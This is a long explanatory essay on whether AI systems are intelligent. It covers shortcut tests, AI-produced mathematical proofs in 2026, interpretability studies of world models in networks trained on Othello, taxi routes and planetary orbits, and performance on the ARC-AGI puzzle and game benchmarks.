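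A test for a suspected shortcut has to change the part of the task that the shortcut relies on. Shuffling the back-row pieces before a chess game hardly affects a program that searches for moves, but human players can no longer use the openings they have memorised, so by this test the humans were using a shortcut.

In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to find ways to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go systems. The program learned to let KataGo surround some of its stones with a ring, and then to surround the ring, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger. Even a moderate human player would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The rules were the same and only the kind of position was different, so what KataGo had learned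 about which stones are safe was narrower than its results suggested.

Language models have failed in similar ways. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another with no prize behind it, and the contestant improves the odds of winning by switching to the remaining door. A commenter on Carpenter's post reported that ChatGPT still recommended switching when the doors were transparent and the contestant could see the prize. A later version got it right. The newer model may have understood the problem better, or its training may have included the trick version. Only testing it on a new variation could distinguish these explanations.

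A system that passes the test may still have used a shortcut, one that also works on the changed task. But a shortcut that works after every change anyone thinks of is hard to distinguish from knowing how to do the task.

### Proofs that nobody had found

The mathematics that AI did in 2026 is much harder to dismiss as unintelligent than its chess was. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He showed that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed ε > 0 the number never exceeds n^(1+ε) once n is large. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Romik (2026), in *A historic day for mathematics*, called the day of the announcement a milestone.

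*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof, which nine mathematicians checked and signed. If the points are complex numbers, two of them are one unit apart when their difference has length 1, so the aim is to find a number system with many elements of length 1. Among numbers of the form a + bi, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length exactly 1. Each further prime that factors this way multiplies the number of ways to build such elements. In larger number systems, a single prime can split into many factors. The new step was to let the number system grow along with the set of points, so that the number of length-1 elements grows fast enough to produce more unit distances than any grid.

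With the illustrative numbers that Alon and colleagues chose, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. An ε that small would make no visible difference to any set of points that could exist, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

Most of the ingredients were already known. Alon and colleagues trace the argument to ideas that several groups of number theorists had used for other purposes, and say that mathematicians had already considered trying larger number systems on this problem. But making this work was subtle, and perhaps most experts believed the conjecture was true. The model's written reasoning includes "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the presentation with the help of an AI tool. Part of the model's argument was "unnecessarily subtle", and Will Sawin, one of the nine, found that a single prime was enough.

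*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a harness that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. Its 22-page draft later arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution, which makes a lucky guess unlikely.

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that it was the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the solution a milestone and stresses that mathematicians and AI models produced it together. A deflationist could therefore say that the machine did only part of the task, but couldn't say the same about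 the unit distance proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. In the summer of 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reported that it was no closer to a solution. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, took the phrase "stochastic parrots" from a 2021 paper that described language models as systems that stitch together likely text without regard to meaning. Many readers missed the irony, so he added a note explaining it.

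The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

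The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can claim to understand the proof, and that AI companies are putting technical validity above understanding. In effect, it denies that the machine has done the task, because it takes the task to be understanding why the hypothesis is true. Many mathematicians had the same complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check well over a thousand cases.

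A deflationist could point to a possible shortcut here. Proof, like chess, has exact rules, and a checker can immediately verify each step, so a machine can make an enormous number of attempts. Blind search is infeasible, since the number of possible texts as long as the Riemann proof has over a billion digits, but a well-guided search might succeed without much insight at any single step. The method did badly when Alpöge changed the task from proving the result to explaining it, which is consistent with a shortcut.

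The unit distance proof fits it poorly. It was short enough for nine people to digest and simplify within days, and a human number theorist would have been proud of its main idea. The Riemann hypothesis is far more famous, but the unit distance proof is better evidence of intelligence, at least until somebody extracts the ideas from those 17 million lines.

Some people have already changed which tasks they count as needing intelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI saying that the company's model wasn't yet building new branches of mathematics. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, Terence Tao expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for. These tasks may well be harder, but before 2026 few people would have said that proving the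 Riemann hypothesis was easy by comparison.

### What would count against the deflationary view

Critics say that no evidence could refute the deflationary view, because its supporters can respond to any machine's success by saying that the task didn't need intelligence after all. The criticism is fair if supporters assume that no machine is intelligent and conclude that any task a machine does doesn't need intelligence, because they could reason this way even if machines did everything. But the performance view can be just as hard to refute if its supporters call anything that does a task intelligent, including a calculator.

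How far a success should change someone's mind depends on what they thought beforehand. Suppose a person is 90% sure that a machine isn't intelligent, and treats this as a separate question from whether the task takes intelligence. The machine then does the task, which rules out the combination of a task that takes intelligence and a machine that has none. If the success was equally likely under the other combinations, they keep their relative weights:

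| Confidence beforehand that the task takes intelligence | Chance afterwards that it does | Chance afterwards that the machine is intelligent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 18% |
| 90% | 47% | 53% |
| 99% | 91% | 92% |

Someone who was 99% sure that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes intelligence can't simply decide that it doesn't once a machine has proved it. They need separate evidence about how the machine did it, as Davis had for Deep Blue, or they have to admit that they were never that sure.

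Each success also adds to the evidence that a machine is intelligent. If a machine does five tasks, each with a 50% chance of requiring intelligence, the chance that it is intelligent rises from 10% to 78%. This holds only if one machine does all five and the tasks are independent. Deep Blue's success at chess is little evidence that AlphaGo is intelligent, and vice versa. A language model that writes essays, passes exams and proves theorems is a better candidate, although a deflationist can argue that one broad shortcut, such as imitating the text it trained on, is enough for all of these tasks.

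The best way to prevent excuses is to say in advance what would count. Hofstadter did this in 1979 by claiming that champion-level chess requires general intelligence, and Deep Blue refuted that particular claim. People had also singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who says it was the challenge people most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Earlier proofs left open whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, and he thinks this one removes that doubt. Still, a warning sign of dangerous ability isn't the same as an agreed test of intelligence. A deflationist who wanted to be refutable could name a task, some small changes to it, and questions about the solution like those Deep Blue couldn't answer, and promise to stop claiming that the machine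 isn't intelligent if it passed.

Supporters of the building view face the same choice once machines build models. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including making better AI. If a machine finds a good new model from unfamiliar data, a supporter could say that building models never took intelligence either, but that would give up the building view. They can still say this about chess and not about model-building, because a method for learning new tasks has to cope with change, and a shortcut by definition fails when the task changes. But some building tasks also have shortcuts, as BACON's hand-picked columns showed. So a supporter has to test automated building on changed tasks too, and accept the result if the machine passes. Chollet has largely committed himself to this by designing his ARC-AGI tests around puzzles that the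 solver hasn't seen before.

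## Whether a system trained to predict builds a model of what it predicts

A deflationist can explain everything a language model does as one broad shortcut, imitating its training text. This explanation works only if a system can imitate text that well without representing what the text describes. The alternative is that training gave the system a world model, an internal state that tracks how the thing it predicts works as well as what that thing's outputs look like. A commuter who has noticed that the train is usually late on Mondays knows a pattern in the outputs. If she also knows that a freight train shares the track on Mondays, she has a small world model, and can work out that the train will be on time when the freight isn't running.

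### Writing a list and predicting one

The argument that prediction leads to world models goes roughly like this:

1. Most text has causes outside the text, such as a disease, a calculation or somebody's plans.
2. Beyond a certain point, a system can predict the text better only by working out what those causes are doing.
3. Training rewards every improvement in prediction.
4. So training pushes a system towards a model of what the text describes.

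Yudkowsky supports the second premise by arguing that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8,051, 83, 97". The person who wrote the list picked two primes and multiplied them, and an imitator could write a similar list the same way. But a predictor that has just read 8,051 has to factor it to predict the next number well. If it can't, it must spread its probability over the 21 two-digit primes, and needs about 4.4 bits to encode the first factor. If it can, it needs only 1 bit, to specify which factor comes first.

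AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example. A doctor who writes that a patient with a cough later developed a fever is only recording what happened. A system that has to predict the fever needs some theory of the disease, although a crude one can be enough because "cough" and "fever" often appear together.

These examples show that predicting the next token well can require more ability than the people who wrote the text had. They are much weaker evidence about what any particular network learns. One critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who has learned nothing can still win a third of the rounds. The weak point is the word "only" in the second premise, because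 a network may run out of capacity or data while there are still plenty of easy patterns to find.

A system trained to predict tokens can contain more than guesses about tokens. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander says that people who assume otherwise confuse two levels, what shaped a system and what happens inside it. Evolution selected people for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing algebra isn't thinking about survival or reproduction. Alexander adds that, according to an increasingly influential theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input.

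Alexander's example from inside a network is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. To do this, the network has to keep track of how many characters the line already has. It represents such quantities as positions along coiled curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody designed this method, and it is nothing like a table of which tokens tend to come before a line break. But evolution also produced the moth's reflex of diving when it hears a bat, so his analogy between training and evolution leaves open whether training gives a network models or reflexes.

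### The octopus on the cable

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text could teach a system what the text means. In their thought experiment, which *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) retells, two people talk through an underwater cable and a deep-sea octopus intercepts the signals. The octopus is very intelligent but knows nothing of life on land. It gets good at predicting replies, eventually replaces one of the speakers, and manages small talk well. Then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

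Bender and Koller conclude that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" because it uses only form (the symbols and their arrangement).

Bender and Koller's octopus argument combines a prediction with a definition. As Guerzhoy (2024) describes it in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, the prediction is that harder questions will necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. This has held up poorly for language models, since current chatbots can suggest how to use sticks against a bear. A defender can answer that chatbots have read a great deal about bears, whereas the octopus heard only two people talking. That is a fair distinction, but it implies that the octopus fails because it has too little text, not because of a limit on what text can teach.

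The definition is harder to refute. Under it, according to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), a translation program would count as working without meaning even if it had a rich model of the world and consulted it for every sentence, as long as it had built the model from language alone. Read this way, the octopus argument concerns reference, the connection between the word "apple" and actual apples, and has no bearing on whether a language model has a world model. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) illustrates the worry with marks that ants accidentally trace in the sand, which may look like a sentence about apples without being about anything.

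*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) replies that reference doesn't determine meaning. The word "unicorn", for instance, has a meaning but refers to nothing. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more practical answer. Language models and image models develop their own numerical representations of concepts, and a simple linear transformation can turn one set into the other well enough to find the right visual concept from a word. Text evidently preserves much of how things in the world relate to one another, such as which are alike. An octopus that had learned these relations would know a lot about coconuts without having seen one.

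### Being nearly right

A better objection to the argument for world models is that different mechanisms can produce almost the same outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a system has recovered the rules of a domain if, in every situation, it allows exactly the next steps that the rules allow. But a system that is nearly always right about the next step may have recovered almost none of the rules.

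"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" gives the example of a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A move is legal unless its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions. Two very different boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, until a column is full on one but not the other.

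Good next-token prediction therefore can't show whether a network has built a model of what it predicts. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or test it where the shortcut would fail.

### A board nobody mentioned

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from Othello and examined its internals. Othello players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the discs' current colours, which aren't in the list and may have changed several times.

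The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of tokens from a vocabulary of 60. It was not given the rules or told that there was a board. In new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible openings. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

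They then used probes, small separate classifiers that predict some property from the numbers inside a network partway through its calculation. Their best probes got the state of a square (black, white or empty) wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. So Li and colleagues edited the internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then let the calculation continue. The network's predictions now fitted the altered board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors, so the network can't have copied those predictions from any game it had seen.

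These probes were themselves small neural networks, and a powerful enough probe might do some of the computation that researchers credit to the network. Linear probes, which are simpler, had got over 20% of squares wrong when trained to identify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the labels swap every turn. Linear probes for these labels were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for colours. Nanda and colleagues could also change how the network represented a disc by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state, with 0.10 errors per position.

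They also found signs of a shortcut. From about halfway through a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier stage of its calculation than the board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Even then, editing the network's representation of the board changed its predictions correctly, so the network seems to have both a model of the board and ways of predicting moves without it.

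Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the synthetic games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but this rose to between 3% and 6% when they had to produce two moves in a row. The models' internal representations of the game were also very similar. Yuan and Søgaard call this a counterexample to Bender and Koller. It does contradict the idea that form can't reveal what produced it, but it doesn't challenge Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

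Othello is also close to an ideal case, because the moves determine the board completely and the network had millions of games in which to learn 60 squares. Evidence from ordinary text is less clear. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites earlier work that found linear representations of places and dates inside Llama 2, but a network can store where cities are without using a map to answer questions about them.

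### Directions around Manhattan

In the taxi experiment, Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, whose real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of road. They took the start and end points of taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions, such as north, north, east. One network trained on the shortest routes and another on random wanderings, and neither saw the map.

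Both networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that weren't in its training data. Probes identified the current intersection in over 90% of cases.

The new tests compared routes with one another. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination can continue in the same ways. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 on recognising this, and the random-route network scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-route network's directions. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's mistakes. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one,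 so occasional random mistakes don't fully explain the network's errors.

They then replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with other legal ones. The table shows how often the networks still produced a valid route to the destination.

| Share of turns replaced at random | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
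| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The second column matters as much as the collapse in the first, which is the result people usually cite. Training only on shortest routes gives a network no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A network trained on all sorts of wandering routes handles detours very well, even though its implied map is incoherent. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a network fragile, and the variety of the training data seems to matter a great deal. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the new tests and handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed at both.

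Vafa and colleagues also gave language models logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both allowed the same seatings. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiment is worth repeating on newer ones.

### Five laws of gravity

The orbit experiment comes closest to the example of Kepler. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the paths of planets as well as Kepler did has also found the force that explains them, as Newton did.

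Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals as a sequence of tokens. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position. The network predicted positions almost perfectly in systems it hadn't seen. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet hasn't moved.

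A few examples never determine a rule, so how a learner fills the gaps depends on what it already assumes. These assumptions are called its inductive bias, and Vafa and colleagues call their method an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune the network, training it briefly on a new task with few examples, and study its guesses about the remaining cases. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends on its state, meaning its mass, position and velocity relative to the star's. A network that had learned this should treat planets in similar states similarly. Across 100 small made-up tasks, this network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

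Then they tested gravity directly. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. They repeated this for the strength of the force across about 10,000 solar systems, and applied symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five random samples. In the formulas, r is the distance and m₁ and m₂ are the masses.

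| Sample | Formula that best fits the network's forces | Depends on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² | Yes |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | No |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | No |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. In three of the five formulas, doubling it would change nothing, and in the fourth the force would rise and fall repeatedly as the planet moved away. The cosines are partly a result of the method, because the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. But those operations are enough to write Newton's law, and the same search found the law in all five samples when it used predictions from a simple program given each planet's true state.

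Vafa and colleagues included two correct force values from every system they tested, which addresses a possible objection that the test was unfair. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because heavy and light planets fall towards their star equally fast. Even a perfect predictor of paths therefore couldn't determine the planet's mass, or the force on it, from the path alone. Within one system only the distance changes, so two force values should be more than enough for a predictor that had learned the inverse-square rule. The comparison program had an advantage, since it received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on simpler systems of two bodies with similar masses. The best formula was then m₁ / e^r, which correctly weakens with distance but is still wrong.

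Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one law. Their results for Othello suggest how this happens. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This network had originally been trained only to produce legal moves, and it had kept enough information about the board to do that.

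The paper's tables also contain evidence on the other side. Networks were tested on new questions about the Othello board, such as which player has more discs. A network that had first learned to predict moves answered this correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had clearly given it useful knowledge of the board, even if that knowledge wasn't organised as a model of the board.

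Vafa and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all trained on text that covers Newton's law many times. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test was small and the models date from mid-2025, so the results don't show how today's models would do. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether AI had yet got from predictions to world models, not whether it ever could.

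### Kepler's ellipses inside a network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which strips were close together, so the network had to learn this. Even after training, the best linear reading of its tokens accounted for only 86% of the variation in true position, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in the network's representation. A network that represents distance this inaccurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

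Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain coordinates. They added small random errors to the past positions during training, because otherwise tiny mistakes built up until planets fell into the sun or flew away. When the network could see 100 past positions, probes could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less accurately, at about 0.9. When it could see only the last two, probes read the force (0.999) more accurately than the ellipse.

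The reason is that Newton's laws need only two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet one unit from the sun moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. If it carried straight on, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). In units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, the pull moves it back towards the sun by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is right to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate the pull, because two points are too few to fit an ellipse. A network given 100 can fit the ellipse and follow it, and Liu and colleagues found that this gave better long-range predictions.

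This explains well why the network didn't find Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that networks can discover such laws. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew what the law required. Every planet in their data orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, which, as they say, find only what the researcher already knows to look for. They didn't fine-tune the network on a new task, so they didn't test whether it would use the force for anything else.

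In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the paper, Liu argues that world models aren't unique. People can tell where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and nobody concludes from this that they have no model of the ball. According to the subtitle, transformers, the type of network in both studies, learn Kepler's laws instead. That is true of the networks Liu and colleagues trained, but they report that the one Vafa and colleagues trained hadn't even learned an accurate map of space.

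If Liu is right, prediction did produce a model, and it was the right one for the data. The extra complexity of Newton's law is justified only if the model must also describe tides, falling apples and comets. A supporter of the compression view should therefore expect a network trained only on ellipses to learn only ellipses. But that model fails on questions it wasn't trained on, and those who argue that prediction produces world models expected more than that.

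### What would count for each side

Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems in which fitting an ellipse is useless. A fair test of this kind would train a network on orbits, pendulums and three-body systems, with no restriction chosen to suit the known law, and then have it learn forces from a few examples. If symbolic regression found the same correct law in every sample, that would be strong evidence that prediction can lead to an understanding of mechanisms. If the law still changed from sample to sample, even with far more data and larger networks, the sceptics' case would be much stronger than it is now. So far the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the experiments.

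Researchers might also change what they train networks to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) proposes training language models to predict several tokens ahead. This fits the Connect-4 example, where two boards look identical if you consider only the next move and differ only in later moves.

Large language models trained on ordinary text are harder to test, because nobody can write down the correct model of everything people write about. Stories allow a partial test, since a reader has to remember who is where and who has what. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters keep track of this in natural stories better than people do. That counts against the idea that language models only stitch together likely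 phrases, though a good score alone doesn't show how a model keeps track. The same paper describes the evidence from games, streets and planets as inconsistent.

A network can also have a world model and fail to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studies the representations that a language model with frozen weights forms of a world described in its input. Earlier work in 2026 had argued that the model might be unable to use these representations in later predictions, but this paper reports that a few worked examples in the input get it to do so.

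## Building models of unfamiliar puzzles and games on the spot

If a model with frozen weights can't build models of its own, it should fail whenever a task has a rule that is new to it. Suppose the input to a language model is "1 → 5, 2 → 8, 4 → 14, 10 →". The rule is to multiply by three and add two, so the answer is 32. A frozen model that gets this right either selected a stored procedure for such lists or formed a small model of the list while reading it.

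A system can build a model using fixed rules. The commuter who revised the train forecast every day never changed the rule for revising it, but the forecasts came to fit that particular train because the counts of late and on-time days held what the commuter had learned. A language model's input can serve the same purpose as those counts, so frozen weights don't rule out building a model of an unfamiliar puzzle or game. The question is how much of the answer was already in the weights.

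Early experiments on in-context learning gave mixed results. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples in its input, and that examples helped larger models more. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels, and language models still sorted texts almost as well as before. Those models had evidently already learned the task and used the examples only to recognise it. But in 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels, so that cheerful film reviews were labelled "negative", and the largest models followed the swapped labels, which they can only have learned from the input.

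Shivam Garg and colleagues avoided the problem of prior knowledge in 2022 by training a network from scratch on lists of numbers, each generated by a different, randomly chosen linear function. They then froze the network and gave it examples from a new function. It predicted further values about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting such functions. The network can't have memorised the new function, but it had trained on a vast number of linear functions, so Chollet could fairly say that the family was familiar. A stronger test needs rules from a family the model wasn't trained on.

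### A rule from two examples

In 2019, Chollet published such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, based on simple notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, show a puzzle in which the solver must shrink a big object and give it the colour of some scattered dots. A simplified version might look like this, with B for blue, R for red and a full stop for an empty cell:

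```
Input            Output
B B . . B B      R . R
B B . R B B      . R .
. . B B . .      R R .
R . B B . .
B B B B . R
B B B B . .
```

In the first example pair, the input has a blue shape and red dots, and each block of four blue cells becomes one red cell in the output. This pair doesn't show whether the output takes the colour of the dots or is always red. A second pair, with a grey shape, green dots and a green output, shows that it takes the colour of the dots. If the new grid has a yellow shape and purple dots, the answer is a small purple shape. The solver has built a model from two examples and run it once. Solvers get two attempts, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right.

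Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, points out that base models still do poorly without reasoning first, however much text they have trained on. The foundation thinks reasoning made the difference because it lets a model adapt while it is running.

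ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for a puzzle in the first version. On its medium setting, o3 scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The best entry in that year's contest reached 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, the leading models were scoring around 95%.

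The usual figure of 100% for humans overstates how well a typical person does, because it means only that each puzzle was solved by at least one person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives the average individual's score as 76% on the first version and 60% on the second, so the best models now score well above the average person on both.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver has to gather evidence by acting, whereas a puzzle provides all the evidence at the start. Each test is a small game on a 64 × 64 grid, in which the player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones hidden, half for testing companies' models and half for its contest.

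The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needed, h, with the number the AI used, a:

level score = (h / a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions on a level where a person takes 10 scores 1%. Credit for beating the human figure is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last level has five times the weight of the first. If an AI finishes the first three levels using twice as many actions as a person and then gets stuck, it earns 25% on each of those levels. They carry 6/15 of the total weight, so it scores 10% for the game.

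Here too, "100%" needs careful interpretation. Ten people tried each game, but the human figure for a level is based on the median among those who finished it, so people who gave up don't lower it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

The table shows how scores on the hidden games rose during 2026. It combines the Foundation's figures with those in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation announced on December 4. The harness is the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves.

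| Month | Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from differences in memory. OpenAI found that the standard harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and kept only its past moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. The model had to work the game out again each turn. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise long histories, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the same weights and a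 sixth of the output.

The Foundation then tested GPT-6 Astra with and without its past reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for about $26,000 with the standard harness, and 99.9% for about $19,000 when Astra could keep its reasoning. The second setup cost less because Astra needed fewer moves. Keeping its reasoning also made up for lower reasoning effort. At medium effort, Astra scored 38.6% without its past reasoning and 98.4% with it. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

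Astra's transcripts are more interesting than its score. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, wrote the mechanics as logical rules, and made up a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Astra won by following the rules it had written for a game it had just encountered, whereas the orbit network gave a different law of force for every sample.

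### Building as a separate step

Some researchers have designed systems that visibly build a model before using it. The purest example is Liao and Gu's CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that has no training before it receives a puzzle. It is then trained to describe that one puzzle in as few bits as possible.

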